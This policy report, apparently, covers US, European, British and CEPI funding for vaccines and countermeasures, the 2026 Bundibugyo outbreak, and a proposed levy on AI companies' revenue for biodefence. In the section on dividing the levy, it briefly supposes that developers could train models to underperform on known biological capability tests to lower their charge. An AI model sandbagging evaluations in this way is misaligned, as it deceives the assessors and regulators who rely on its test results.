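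BARDA takes the most promising candidates through later trials and helps manufacturers increase production. Project BioShield pays for the last stage of development, the first purchases and any studies that the FDA requires after approval. It covers only the 17 threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally identified so far. Some of what it buys goes into federal warehouses, and the manufacturer stores and manages the rest.

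After the FDA approves a product, the stockpile can take over the cost of storing it and replacing expired doses. BARDA passed two products to the stockpile in 2025 and expects to pass on up to eleven more by 2029. In ASPR's table, replacement costs for all thirteen rise from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029, almost the stockpile's entire budget for 2026. The table adds up to $2.8 billion over five years, but the accompanying text gives a total of $854 million, with no explanation for the difference. ASPR warns that products without other customers may disappear if the stockpile can't afford them, and the government would then lose what it spent on developing them.

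### The latest budgets

The White House wants to spend less on this system in 2027. The table compares the main budgets, in millions of dollars, from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) with the sums requested by the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition.

| Programme | 2025 final | 2026 enacted | 2027 White House request | 2027 industry request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
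| BARDA advanced development | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 | 1,400 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 | 410 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,588 |

The White House's 2027 budget request would cut BARDA's funding for advanced development by $290 million, or 28 percent. A company that gave BARDA $290 million that year would only restore the previous year's budget. ASPR's short summary, *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, shows a cut of $396 million, but about $106 million of that is salaries that would move to another budget line. The White House would also eliminate BARDA's $10 million budget for Disease X.

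Congress had not agreed to these cuts by late November 2026. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a temporary law was keeping spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December. In June, the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would raise spending on BioShield and the stockpile, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026). The bill would also raise NIH's funding by 0.2 percent, although the White House had asked for a $5.2 billion cut.

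Even the 2026 budgets are far below what the agencies say they need. ASPR estimates the need at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, and the shortfall at $33.5 billion if funding stays at the level the White House proposed for 2026. Congress then approved roughly $675 million more than that proposal for the four programmes in the table. Doing so every year would shrink the shortfall by two or three billion dollars. Most of the gap is at BARDA. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, BARDA wants $33.2 billion for the next three years and would receive $5.3 billion at the proposed 2026 level.

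These estimates come from the agencies that would spend the money, and ASPR says the estimates don't account for competing priorities. They are better evidence of which work is unfunded than of how much Congress should spend.

### CEPI, the European Union and Britain

CEPI pays for vaccines that no single country has enough reason to develop alone. Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust set it up in 2017 with $460 million (Parpia, 2026, *Moderna Secures CEPI Funding for mRNA Bird Flu Vaccine*). It still depends on donors' yearly decisions, even though a vaccine takes much longer than a year to develop. The Senate's draft FY 2027 bill would make US money for CEPI available for one year, compared with two years for most other global health programmes (KFF, 2026, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*).

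The European Union's main funder is HERA, the European Commission's department for health emergencies. The Commission created it in 2021 and gave it about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, largely from existing programmes. HERA funds research, buys countermeasures and pays vaccine makers to keep spare factory capacity. Contracts signed in 2023 cost up to €160 million a year and reserve capacity to make 325 million doses a year in an emergency.

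Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put government spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year, only part of which goes to countermeasures. The government has also signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna, under which the company built an mRNA vaccine factory in England that could switch to a new vaccine in a pandemic. The government recently added an AI Biosecurity Lab.

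### What public money has achieved

By March 2026, BARDA's investments had led to 110 FDA approvals, licences and clearances. The count includes diagnostic tests and new uses for existing products, so the number of new vaccines and drugs is much smaller. Project BioShield has invested in 39 products since 2007, and 27 have reached the stockpile or a manufacturer's reserve. Two vaccines and six treatments that it funded have been used in recent emergencies, including outbreaks of mpox and Ebola.

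Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is the best-known success. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov't Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) describes it as a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department. The programme began in May 2020 and funded several vaccines at once. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, on delivery and only if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Pfizer could afford to develop the vaccine without an advance, so this pull funding was enough. Moderna, which had never sold a product, received up to $955 million in push funding for development, followed in August by an order for 100 million doses worth about $1.5 billion.

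The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Manufacturers had been making doses while the trials were still running, which saved months but meant the government would lose money on any vaccine that failed. The government promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, for example, and the FDA never authorised their vaccine.

Two of the conditions that made Warp Speed fast would be missing in many other emergencies. Researchers had already spent years studying coronaviruses and mRNA, and COVID-19 was spreading so widely that the trials recorded enough infections within months to show whether the vaccines worked. Money alone could not produce trial results that quickly for a disease as rare as anthrax.

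The mpox vaccine Jynneos shows that a product stockpiled for one disease can be useful against another. The US government supported its development because it feared an attack with smallpox, a close relative of mpox. The FDA licensed it against both diseases in 2019, so health workers had a vaccine to offer when mpox spread around the world in 2022. Later US studies estimated that two doses prevented 66 to 89 percent of cases.

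But the government had let most of its supply expire. The New York Times reported in August 2022 that the stockpile once held about 20 million doses but had only 2,400 usable ones when the outbreak reached the United States that May. Hundreds of thousands more had to stay in Denmark until the FDA approved the plant that had filled the vials. BARDA now plans to buy a more stable, freeze-dried version to replace the doses that health workers used.

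### Funding surges and dependence on one supplier

Emergency money tends to arrive late and pay for products against the disease already in the news. In December 2014, after thousands of people had died of Ebola in West Africa, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding. BARDA's regular budget for advanced development, which has to fund work between emergencies, stayed between $950 million and $1.05 billion from 2023 to 2026. ASPR reports that the only licensed products against filoviruses still cover only the Zaire virus, which caused the West African epidemic.

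Funding for bird flu vaccines rose and fell even faster. HHS awarded Moderna $176 million for an mRNA influenza vaccine in July 2024, when H5N1 was spreading among American dairy cattle, and another $590 million in January 2025. It cancelled both awards, worth $766 million, in May 2025, as Undark (2026) reports. The vaccine had done well in an early trial. The cancellation also ended the government's right to buy pre-pandemic influenza vaccine from Moderna, according to The Dispatch.

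Steadier spending can still leave other needs underfunded. In March 2021, the New York Times reported that Emergent BioSolutions' anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the US Strategic National Stockpile's budget of roughly $500 million a year for most of the previous decade. The government had a reason to keep buying, since Emergent made the only licensed anthrax vaccine and had almost no other customers for it. But the purchases left less money for other supplies, including the masks that hospitals lacked in 2020.

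The planned share is now much smaller. ASPR's table of replacement costs includes $30 million a year for Cyfendus, Emergent's newer anthrax vaccine, which is 3 percent of the stockpile's 2026 budget. ASPR says it reduced its earlier estimates for Cyfendus and three other products because those estimates did not match past budgets or factory output. The government continues to depend on Emergent for several products, since it still plans to buy the company's botulism antitoxin and an older smallpox vaccine for the stockpile.

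### The end of BARDA's mRNA programme

HHS announced on 5 August 2025 that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The announcement names only two outright terminations, at Emory University and Tiba Biotech, though news reports often describe all 22 projects as cancelled contracts. In other cases BARDA removed the mRNA work from a wider contract or rejected a proposal. Some projects near completion could continue. HHS also told the manager of BARDA's venture investments to stop buying shares in companies for their mRNA work.

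Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that the money would go to safer and broader types of vaccine. He was right that protection against infection fades and that new variants can partly escape it. But the COVID-19 vaccines substantially reduced severe illness and death, which is the protection that matters most in a pandemic. He also left out how quickly manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus.

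Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, was still defending the decision in February 2026. He told reporters that he believed in mRNA technology but that the companies behind it had made more than $50 billion from COVID-19 vaccines and "can fund their own research," according to BioSpace's *FDA's Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026).

A company with a profitable vaccine may well pay to improve it. But KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* reports the view that private investors won't fund trials and large-scale manufacturing of bird flu vaccines, because nobody will buy them until a pandemic begins. Makary's reasoning should also worry anyone who wants AI companies to contribute, because if officials treat a rich company's ability to pay as a reason to withdraw public money, its contribution may not increase total funding.

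CEPI has replaced a small part of the lost funding. It agreed to give Moderna up to $54.3 million for a phase 3 trial of the bird flu vaccine, Parpia reports. That is about 7 percent of the award that HHS cancelled, which also covered other influenza vaccines. American public money has since gone to mRNA vaccines again, through CEPI. The State Department backs CEPI's programme for vaccines against Bundibugyo virus, and one of the candidates that CEPI funds is an mRNA vaccine from Moderna. This doesn't directly contradict HHS's policy, because HHS had aimed its criticism at vaccines for respiratory infections.

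### The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak

Bundibugyo virus causes a form of Ebola disease. Scientists identified it after an outbreak in Uganda in 2007, and it caused another in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012. The 2026 outbreak is by far the largest. By 30 November, the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

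No approved vaccine existed for Bundibugyo virus, and before 2026 nobody had tested one designed for it in people. The US government had concentrated on related viruses, with BARDA supporting two vaccine candidates for Sudan virus and two for Marburg virus. For Bundibugyo, BARDA's July 2026 plans were only to start developing products as needed during the outbreak. NIH hopes to bring to phase 1 an antibody treatment meant to work against the Zaire, Sudan and Bundibugyo viruses.

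Researchers therefore had two options. They could test Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against Zaire virus, in the hope that it would protect against a related one, or they could adapt an existing platform to Bundibugyo. They did both:

- In May, the World Health Organization recommended giving priority to two candidates. One was ChAdOx1 BDBV, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, which uses the same platform as the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The other, rVSV Bundibugyo, came from the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative.
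- On 13 July, Oxford announced the first human trial of its vaccine, in 50 healthy adults. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, and CEPI had promised up to $8.6 million to begin with, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026).
- In early October, a second early trial of the Oxford vaccine began in Uganda, as Sandle (2026), in *Uganda launches first Phase I trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*, reports. An efficacy trial called Tumaini began in the Congo the same month, at first with Ervebo alone.
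- On 30 November, the first Tumaini participants received the Oxford vaccine. Moderna's mRNA vaccine had arrived in the country and was due to join the trial shortly.

The Tumaini trial recruits people who have been in contact with a confirmed patient. They face a higher risk than the general population, so researchers can learn whether a vaccine works from fewer volunteers. The trial can also add new vaccines as they become ready, which saves the time of setting up a separate trial for each one.

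CEPI is funding the trial and the development of the Oxford and Moderna vaccines. Its programme draws on money from the European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea, Italy, a private foundation called the Fund for Science and Technology, and CEPI's own general funds. Governments had supported Ervebo for longer. Canadian government scientists designed it, and BARDA helped pay for its development and bought doses through Project BioShield. Ervebo was the first vaccine ready for Tumaini because of that earlier spending, but nobody yet knows whether it protects people against Bundibugyo.

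The response was quick by the standards of vaccine development, but 140 days passed between Oxford's announcement of its first human trial and the first dose in the efficacy trial. This stage alone took longer than the 100 Days Mission allows for developing a vaccine. The Serum Institute had hundreds of thousands of doses by mid-July, so manufacturing was not the main obstacle. The developers still needed human safety data, permission from the Congolese regulator, and a recommendation from the World Health Organization's advisers, who considered animal results as well as the early human trials.

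Researchers could have done much of this before the outbreak, because an early trial in healthy volunteers doesn't need an epidemic. CEPI's initial $8.6 million was less than 1 percent of BARDA's advanced development budget for 2026, and less than the $10 million BARDA receives for Disease X, funding that the White House wants to remove. A funder in 2020 could not have known that Bundibugyo would cause the next large outbreak, so it would have had to pay for early trials of vaccines against many viruses and accept that most of those vaccines would never be used. That would still probably have cost far less than developing one vaccine to a full licence.

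### What only governments can do

Governments would still be needed even with more private money, because several steps require legal powers that companies and foundations don't have. For example, a donor can pay for a vaccine trial, but only a regulator can authorise the vaccine for general use. In the Congo, the World Health Organization's advisers could recommend the Oxford vaccine for Tumaini, but the national regulator had to approve its entry. A regulator is also harder for a donor to influence if it doesn't depend on the donor's money.

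Governments can compel people and companies to act. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can require a manufacturer to fill a federal order before its other orders, and it used this power to obtain supplies for Operation Warp Speed. The government can also use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for compensation but can't stop the work. A private funder has to negotiate for factory time and patent licenses in advance, and may find that a supplier has already promised the factory time to somebody else.

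Liability protection also requires legislation. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, the US health secretary can protect those who make, distribute or give a countermeasure from most lawsuits over injuries. The main exception is wilful misconduct. A separate federal programme can compensate people who suffer serious harm. Without protection from lawsuits, a manufacturer might refuse to supply millions of people with a new vaccine that had been through only a short trial, since even rare side effects could lead to thousands of claims. An AI company could promise to pay any damages the manufacturer owed, but it could not remove an injured person's right to sue.

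Governments are less exclusively responsible for mass purchases. Gavi buys vaccines for many countries, and a rich foundation could buy a few million doses. But Gavi gets most of its money from governments, and few private donors could match national purchases for long. The US stockpile holds products worth $11.9 billion, and the pandemic influenza programme aims for enough domestic capacity to produce 660 million doses of vaccine ingredient within six months of manufacturers receiving a suitable virus. Keeping such capacity ready requires a buyer who keeps paying in years without a pandemic.

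Some research also depends on governments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has one of the two laboratories in the world approved to work with live smallpox virus. A company could fund a new smallpox drug from computer design through human safety trials, but it would still need one of those laboratories to test the drug against the live virus.

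## Estimating the cost and the companies' share

Filling the gaps that governments leave could cost anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to a hundred billion, depending on which gaps a funder chooses. The lower sum could pay to take a vaccine against one neglected disease into mid-stage trials, and the higher one could keep enough factories ready to vaccinate most of the world within months. The AI companies' fair share is harder to estimate, because nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from AI.

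### Building the bill from unit costs

*Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas et al., 2018) gives the best-known estimate for early development, from the laboratory to the end of phase 2a, the smaller first part of phase 2. Taking a single candidate that far would cost $31 million to $68 million if it met no setbacks. Because most candidates fail, getting at least one through from a laboratory start would cost $319 million to $469 million, including the money spent on failures.

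Gouglas and colleagues estimated a total cost of $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion for 11 epidemic diseases. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives*, a review, cites this range as a minimum. The total is less than 11 times the cost for one disease, partly because some of the diseases already had candidates in trials. US prices rose by about 28 percent between 2018 and 2025, so the same work would now cost roughly $3.6 billion to $4.7 billion.

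Late-stage trials have no standard price. Development awards to Moderna alone ranged from $54.3 million for its bird flu trial to $955 million for its COVID-19 vaccine. The table below uses an illustrative range of $100 million to $500 million per disease.

Factory costs depend on how much capacity the funder wants. The European Union's reserve contracts work out at up to $0.53 a year for each dose of capacity, at 2023 exchange rates. At that price, reserving capacity for 2 billion doses a year would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

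A stockpile's yearly cost is the number of doses times the price per dose, divided by the shelf life in years. The table again uses invented figures, with 10 million doses for each disease at $20 a dose, replaced every five years.

| Item, for 11 diseases | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| Early development to the end of phase 2a | $3.6–4.7 billion |
| Late trials (illustrative) | $1.1–5.5 billion |
| Reserved factory capacity, 2 billion doses a year | $10.6 billion |
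| Stockpiles, bought once and replaced once (illustrative) | $4.4 billion |
| Total | $19.7–25.2 billion |

The total is about $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, and the factories account for around half. A funder that left the factories to governments would need only $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion a year. The true range is wider than the table shows, since Gouglas and colleagues estimated that early development alone could cost from $1.2 billion to $8.4 billion. Many late-stage trials have to wait for an outbreak, so a fund would need to be able to hold money for years.

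### Why whole-programme estimates are larger

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate the cost of a much more ambitious plan to build enough factory capacity to vaccinate 70 percent of the world against a new virus within six months. It would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, or $110 billion over ten years before discounting.

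The estimate also starts from unit costs. The capacity to make one vaccine course a year costs $1.50 for mRNA vaccines and $3 for other types. A third of the capacity would be for mRNA, so the average is $2.50, and capacity for 24 billion courses a year would cost $60 billion. Plant and equipment lose 8 percent of their value each year, which accounts for the $5 billion.

Vaccinating 70 percent of 8 billion people in six months requires capacity for about 11 billion courses a year. The plan includes more than twice that because manufacturers would have to start production before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Glennerster and colleagues assume that 30 percent of the capacity would be making a successful vaccine from the start. Another 40 percent could switch to one after two to six months, and the rest would be useless in that pandemic.

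They concentrate on factories because production caused most of the delay during COVID-19. The world took about two years from detecting the virus to making enough vaccine for 70 percent of its people. At their peak, mRNA manufacturers made 580 million doses a month, and at that rate they would have needed more than a year and a half to supply that many people. With the extra factories already built, the world would reach 70 percent coverage about seven months sooner than if it invested only once a pandemic began.

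The global plan costs more than the unit-cost estimate mainly because it covers everyone and builds new capacity, whereas the European contracts pay manufacturers to keep some existing capacity free. If costs scale with population, a US-only version would need about $2.5 billion upfront. The global plan does not include vaccine development, so a funder who paid for the whole plan would still have to pay for the trials in the table.

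*The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), a plan for 15 US technology priorities, would cost about $10 billion a year for ten years. The total is close to that of the global factory plan, but the spending is quite different, covering disease surveillance, better protective equipment and laboratory safety as well as prototype vaccines and flexible manufacturing. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which wrote the plan, made AI its sixteenth priority in July 2026 but did not estimate the cost of adding it. US agencies' estimate of $66.9 billion over five years is higher per year because it also includes basic research and the upkeep of existing stockpiles.

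None of these totals shows how much it would be best to spend. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that their plan would leave the world $504 billion better off, after costs, than waiting. A plan half the size would gain $303 billion, and one with nearly twice the capacity, at $113 billion up front, would gain $705 billion. Each additional dollar brings a smaller gain, but even the largest version would pay for itself many times over. No comparable figure exists for research. Glennerster, Che and colleagues say in a later chapter, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, that work on the best level of research spending is still under way.

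### How much spending the AI risk would justify

Those gains come almost entirely from natural pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate the severity of outbreaks, and the last 20 years of data to estimate their frequency. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 percent a year. Another model, cited in the later chapter, suggests at least one every 50 years, or about 2 percent a year. Neither estimate accounts for AI.

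A simple formula gives the most that a funder should spend each year because of AI:

justified spending = *p* × *L* × *f*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of a pandemic that would not have happened without help from AI, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *f* is the fraction of that loss the programme would avert.

Glennerster and colleagues' figures for COVID-19 provide a value for *L*. They count 21.3 million deaths and value each life at $1.3 million, which comes to $27.7 trillion. Lost economic output adds $13.8 trillion and lost schooling $10 trillion. The total is about $50 trillion.

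Their results also imply a value for *f*. They expect the next major pandemic to cause losses worth $8.4 trillion today, much less than $50 trillion because the pandemic may be decades away. Vaccines would avert $785 billion of this with the extra factories and $246 billion without them. The factories would therefore avert an additional $539 billion, or about 6 percent of the loss. The share is this small because people would get vaccines eventually in either case, and much of the harm would come before any vaccine was ready.

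No study provides a value for *p*, so the table uses three illustrative probabilities, the highest a hundred times the lowest. It also shows what companies would owe if their share of the factory plan's cost equaled AI's share of the total risk, assuming a natural risk of 1 percent a year. The plan costs about $7.4 billion a year, with $5 billion for upkeep and $2.4 billion for 4 percent interest on the initial $60 billion.

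| Illustrative yearly probability | Expected loss per year | Most that a funder should spend per year | AI's share of total risk | Companies' share of the factory plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 billion | $0.3 billion | 1% | $73 million |
| 0.1% | $50 billion | $3 billion | 9% | $670 million |
| 1% | $500 billion | $30 billion | 50% | $3.7 billion |

If AI were the only source of risk, the factory plan would break even at a pandemic probability of about 0.25 percent a year. Glennerster and colleagues also expect to recover 70 percent of the cost by renting out factories between pandemics, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.07 percent. Their own stress test produced a similar figure, with waiting becoming the better choice only if the chance of a pandemic were 20 times lower, or roughly 0.05 percent a year.

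Natural pandemics already justify the factories, however, so the more useful question is how to divide the cost. The uncertainty matters slightly less here, because the companies' share can't exceed the total cost, so a hundredfold change in the probability changes their payment about fiftyfold. That range still runs from a modest donation to one of the largest biodefence budgets in the world.

The other inputs are also uncertain. An attack might fail to spread and cause far less harm than COVID-19, or it might be much worse than anything on record. Glennerster and colleagues cap severity at a high estimate for the 1918 influenza pandemic, and removing the cap raises their expected yearly loss from $712 billion to about $1.5 trillion. The fraction averted could be lower for an attack than for a natural outbreak, because an attacker could choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover.

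The formula gives an upper limit rather than a budget, because the first few projects usually provide most of the benefit. *Optimal global spending for group A Streptococcus vaccine research and development* (Tortorice, Ferranna and Bloom, 2023) accounts for this by including each project's cost and chance of success. A simplified version shows why including them matters.

Suppose, for illustration, that each vaccine project costs $100 million and has a one-in-six chance of success, and that the first success is worth $3 billion. The first project is worth funding because its expected value is $500 million. The tenth matters only if the first nine have all failed. Its chance of being the first success is (5/6)⁹ × 1/6, or about 3.2 percent, so its expected value is $97 million, slightly less than it costs. The funder should therefore stop at nine projects and spend $900 million rather than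 the full $3 billion that a success is worth. If a success were worth $30 billion, the funder should back 22 projects, and if it were worth $300 million, the funder should back none. Real candidates often fail for the same reason, which would make the later projects worth even less.

### What a share of revenue would raise

Since the payment can't yet be based on risk, a fixed share of revenue is the obvious substitute. Anthropic has published the best revenue figures, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion. That is the latest year whose accounts should have been audited, because US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for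 the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less reliable. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion.

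| Revenue base | Revenue | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (annual accounts) | $4.585 billion | $4.6 million | $46 million | $138 million |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 (interim) | $33.24 billion | $33 million | $332 million | $997 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter times four (unaudited) | $67.8 billion | $68 million | $678 million | $2.0 billion |
| OpenAI, run rate for November 2026 (unaudited) | $50 billion | $50 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
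| Both companies at their latest rate (unaudited) | $117.8 billion | $118 million | $1.2 billion | $3.5 billion |

At the latest rate, 0.1 percent from both companies would cover between a quarter and a third of the early development costs for the 11 diseases. It would replace less than half of the $290 million that the White House wants to cut from BARDA. A payment of 1 percent would cover roughly half of the unit-cost bill. At 3 percent, the companies could pay that whole bill and have at least $1 billion a year left over, which is about half the yearly cost of the global factory plan. But raising the initial $60 billion for the factories would take 17 years.

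The choice of year affects the payment more than the choice between 1 and 3 percent. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is $138 million, but 1 percent of its latest annualised revenue is $678 million. Revenue may not keep growing this fast. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had not risen in two months and that its quarterly results were almost 20 percent below its own projections. A vaccine programme needs steady funding for a decade, so an agreement could use average revenue over several years and set a minimum payment in dollars.

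These sums are small beside what the companies spend on computing. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, well above its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Financial Express reports an increase for the first nine months of 2026 that implies spending of about $18.8 billion. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue over those months would equal about 5 percent of that spending. The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 35 times the ten-year cost for the 11 diseases, though the commitments are spread over many years.

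High spending doesn't prove that the companies can easily afford more. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). But contributing 1 percent of its revenue, or $100 million, would have increased that loss by less than 1 percent. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

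A charge on operating profit would have raised nothing from either company that quarter. It would also have depended on accounting choices. Anthropic's costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and without those charges the company would have made an operating profit. Revenue is a better basis for charging a young industry that reinvests most of what it earns.

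### Dividing the bill among companies

Each company's share of the cost would differ greatly depending on whether it was based on revenue, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or assessed biological capability. For example, imagine that three companies must share a $1 billion bill. Company A sells a popular assistant that could significantly help someone build a biological weapon. Company B trains equally large models but leaves out most biological data, so its models could not give significant help. Company C earns little and gives away a model that is as capable in biology as A's.

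| Basis for dividing the bill | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $60 billion, $35 billion and $5 billion | $600 million | $350 million | $50 million |
| Training compute in the ratio 4:4:2 | $400 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| Equal shares for models above a biological capability threshold | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |

A charge based on revenue is the easiest to collect and the closest to ability to pay, but it has little connection with risk. In the example, Company B pays $350 million even though it took care to avoid the danger. Revenue also needs to be defined carefully. The Russian-language news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud partner kept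 $20 (invented figures), one company could report $100 and the other $80 for the same sale.

A company could exploit such differences by rewriting its contracts with cloud partners. It could also bundle a model with other software and assign most of the price to that software, or earn money from advertising if the rules covered only subscriptions. Large technology groups would have the most opportunity to do this, because they use their models inside products they already sell. Basing the charge on what customers pay, before any partner takes a share, would prevent companies from lowering it by rewriting cloud contracts. Bundled products would still need a rule for dividing the price.

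Training compute is a better guide to general capability, and regulators already use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A compute charge would reach Company C, which a revenue charge almost misses. But it would encourage developers to keep just below any threshold, or to divide training between legally separate companies. They could also train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and pay the charge only on the small model's training. Specialised biology tools would escape the charge almost entirely because they need much less compute than a general assistant.

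A charge on assessed biological capability comes closest to the polluter-pays principle, since Company B would pay less for leaving out dangerous data. It is also the easiest to manipulate while developers choose most of their own tests. A company could train its model to do badly on known questions, avoid the hardest tests, or argue for a higher threshold. Companies that honestly reported dangerous capabilities would pay more. Outside assessors with secret questions would reduce the problem, but they would need full access to the models.

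Assessors would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. A company could reduce its charge by improving its safeguards only if they were on during testing, but assessors would then have to estimate how often determined users get past them. For an open-weight model, it makes sense to test without safeguards, because users can remove them.

The most practical rule would probably use an independent capability test to determine which companies pay and revenue to determine how much. In the example, Company B would owe nothing, while A would pay $923 million and C $77 million. A minimum fee of $150 million would roughly double C's payment, so a company could not avoid a substantial charge by giving a dangerous model away. Independent academic groups could not pay such a fee, so a government would have to decide whether to exempt them or restrict what they release.

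## Company cash: start-up investments and foundation grants

AI developers have put cash into biodefence by buying shares in start-ups and by making grants, mostly through organisations that own shares in the developer. Cash can pay for animal studies, trial staff and factory time, which computing credits can't. Very little of the money has clearly gone to countermeasures, though sums as high as $156 billion have appeared in headlines.

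### How equity funding works

An investor in a start-up pays cash for newly issued shares. A seed round is usually the first large sale of this kind, before the company has a product. The start-up spends the money on salaries, equipment and experiments, and does not have to repay it. If the company succeeds, the investors can sell their shares at a profit, and if it fails, they may lose their whole investment. Equity is therefore push funding, except that the funder may get its money back.

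Suppose that investors pay $15 million for a fifth of a start-up. Later share sales cut their stake to a tenth, and a drug company then buys the start-up for $300 million, so they receive $30 million. If the chance of this outcome is one in six and they otherwise get nothing, their expected return is $5 million, and the investment costs them $10 million on average. If the chance is one in two, it costs them nothing on average. (All these figures are invented.)

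A dollar of equity pays for the same experiment as a dollar of grant money, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers are bearing the cost of the risks they create, because a developer that expects to profit from its shares isn't bearing a cost. The investment may still be useful if nobody else would have made it.

Equity also gives investors a reason to care what the company sells. A start-up that can't find a buyer for its biodefence products will come under pressure to use the same laboratory for something more profitable, as Ascletis did when it moved from antivirals to metabolic disease. A grant agreement can limit the money to one purpose, but a share purchase usually doesn't unless the investor negotiates a separate promise.

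### Valthos and Red Queen Bio

Valthos, a New York company that makes biosecurity software, announced $30 million of funding in October 2025. The investors included the OpenAI Startup Fund and the venture capital firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund. They did not announce how much each had paid, and some reports wrongly credit OpenAI with the whole sum. The fund's share may not have been OpenAI's own cash, because OpenAI said when it launched the fund in 2021 that Microsoft and other partners were supplying the money.

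Valthos said at its launch that its software would identify biological threats and help update countermeasures against them. The likely buyers are government agencies that watch for outbreaks and drug companies that need to know whether a product still works against a changed microbe. These customers already exist, which makes Valthos an easier investment than a vaccine company. But a manufacturer that learns from the software that its antibody no longer works would still need money for a trial of a new one.

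Red Queen Bio is closer to making countermeasures itself. Seetharaman reports in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* that OpenAI led the company's $15 million seed round in November 2025. Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures also invested, so OpenAI again contributed only part of the $15 million. The founders spun the company out of Helix Nano, which develops mRNA treatments and had already worked with OpenAI on tests of biological risk.

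According to TechInformed, the founders plan to map the threats that AI could make possible and build countermeasures before anyone needs them. They intend to use leading AI models, automated laboratories and reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system improves through trial and reward. Governments are the obvious buyers, but the largest, the United States, may not want an mRNA product, because HHS began winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine work in 2025.

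The founders want to "scale biological defenses" as AI capabilities advance. Co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi told Seetharaman that biological capabilities were advancing faster than the team had expected, and that defences should grow at least as quickly as efforts to misuse the models. This is a reasonable plan for laboratory design, because every better model that helps an attacker could also help Red Queen Bio find a drug target.

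A seed round is a fixed sum, such as $15 million, and does not grow as AI models become more capable. Linking defence spending to AI progress would require a formula, such as a fixed share of the developer's revenue.

The seed round would cover only between a fifth and a half of the $31 million to $68 million it costs to take one vaccine candidate through phase 2a without setbacks. Red Queen Bio will need more money before it can show that a product works in people, and later investors will ask who will buy the product.

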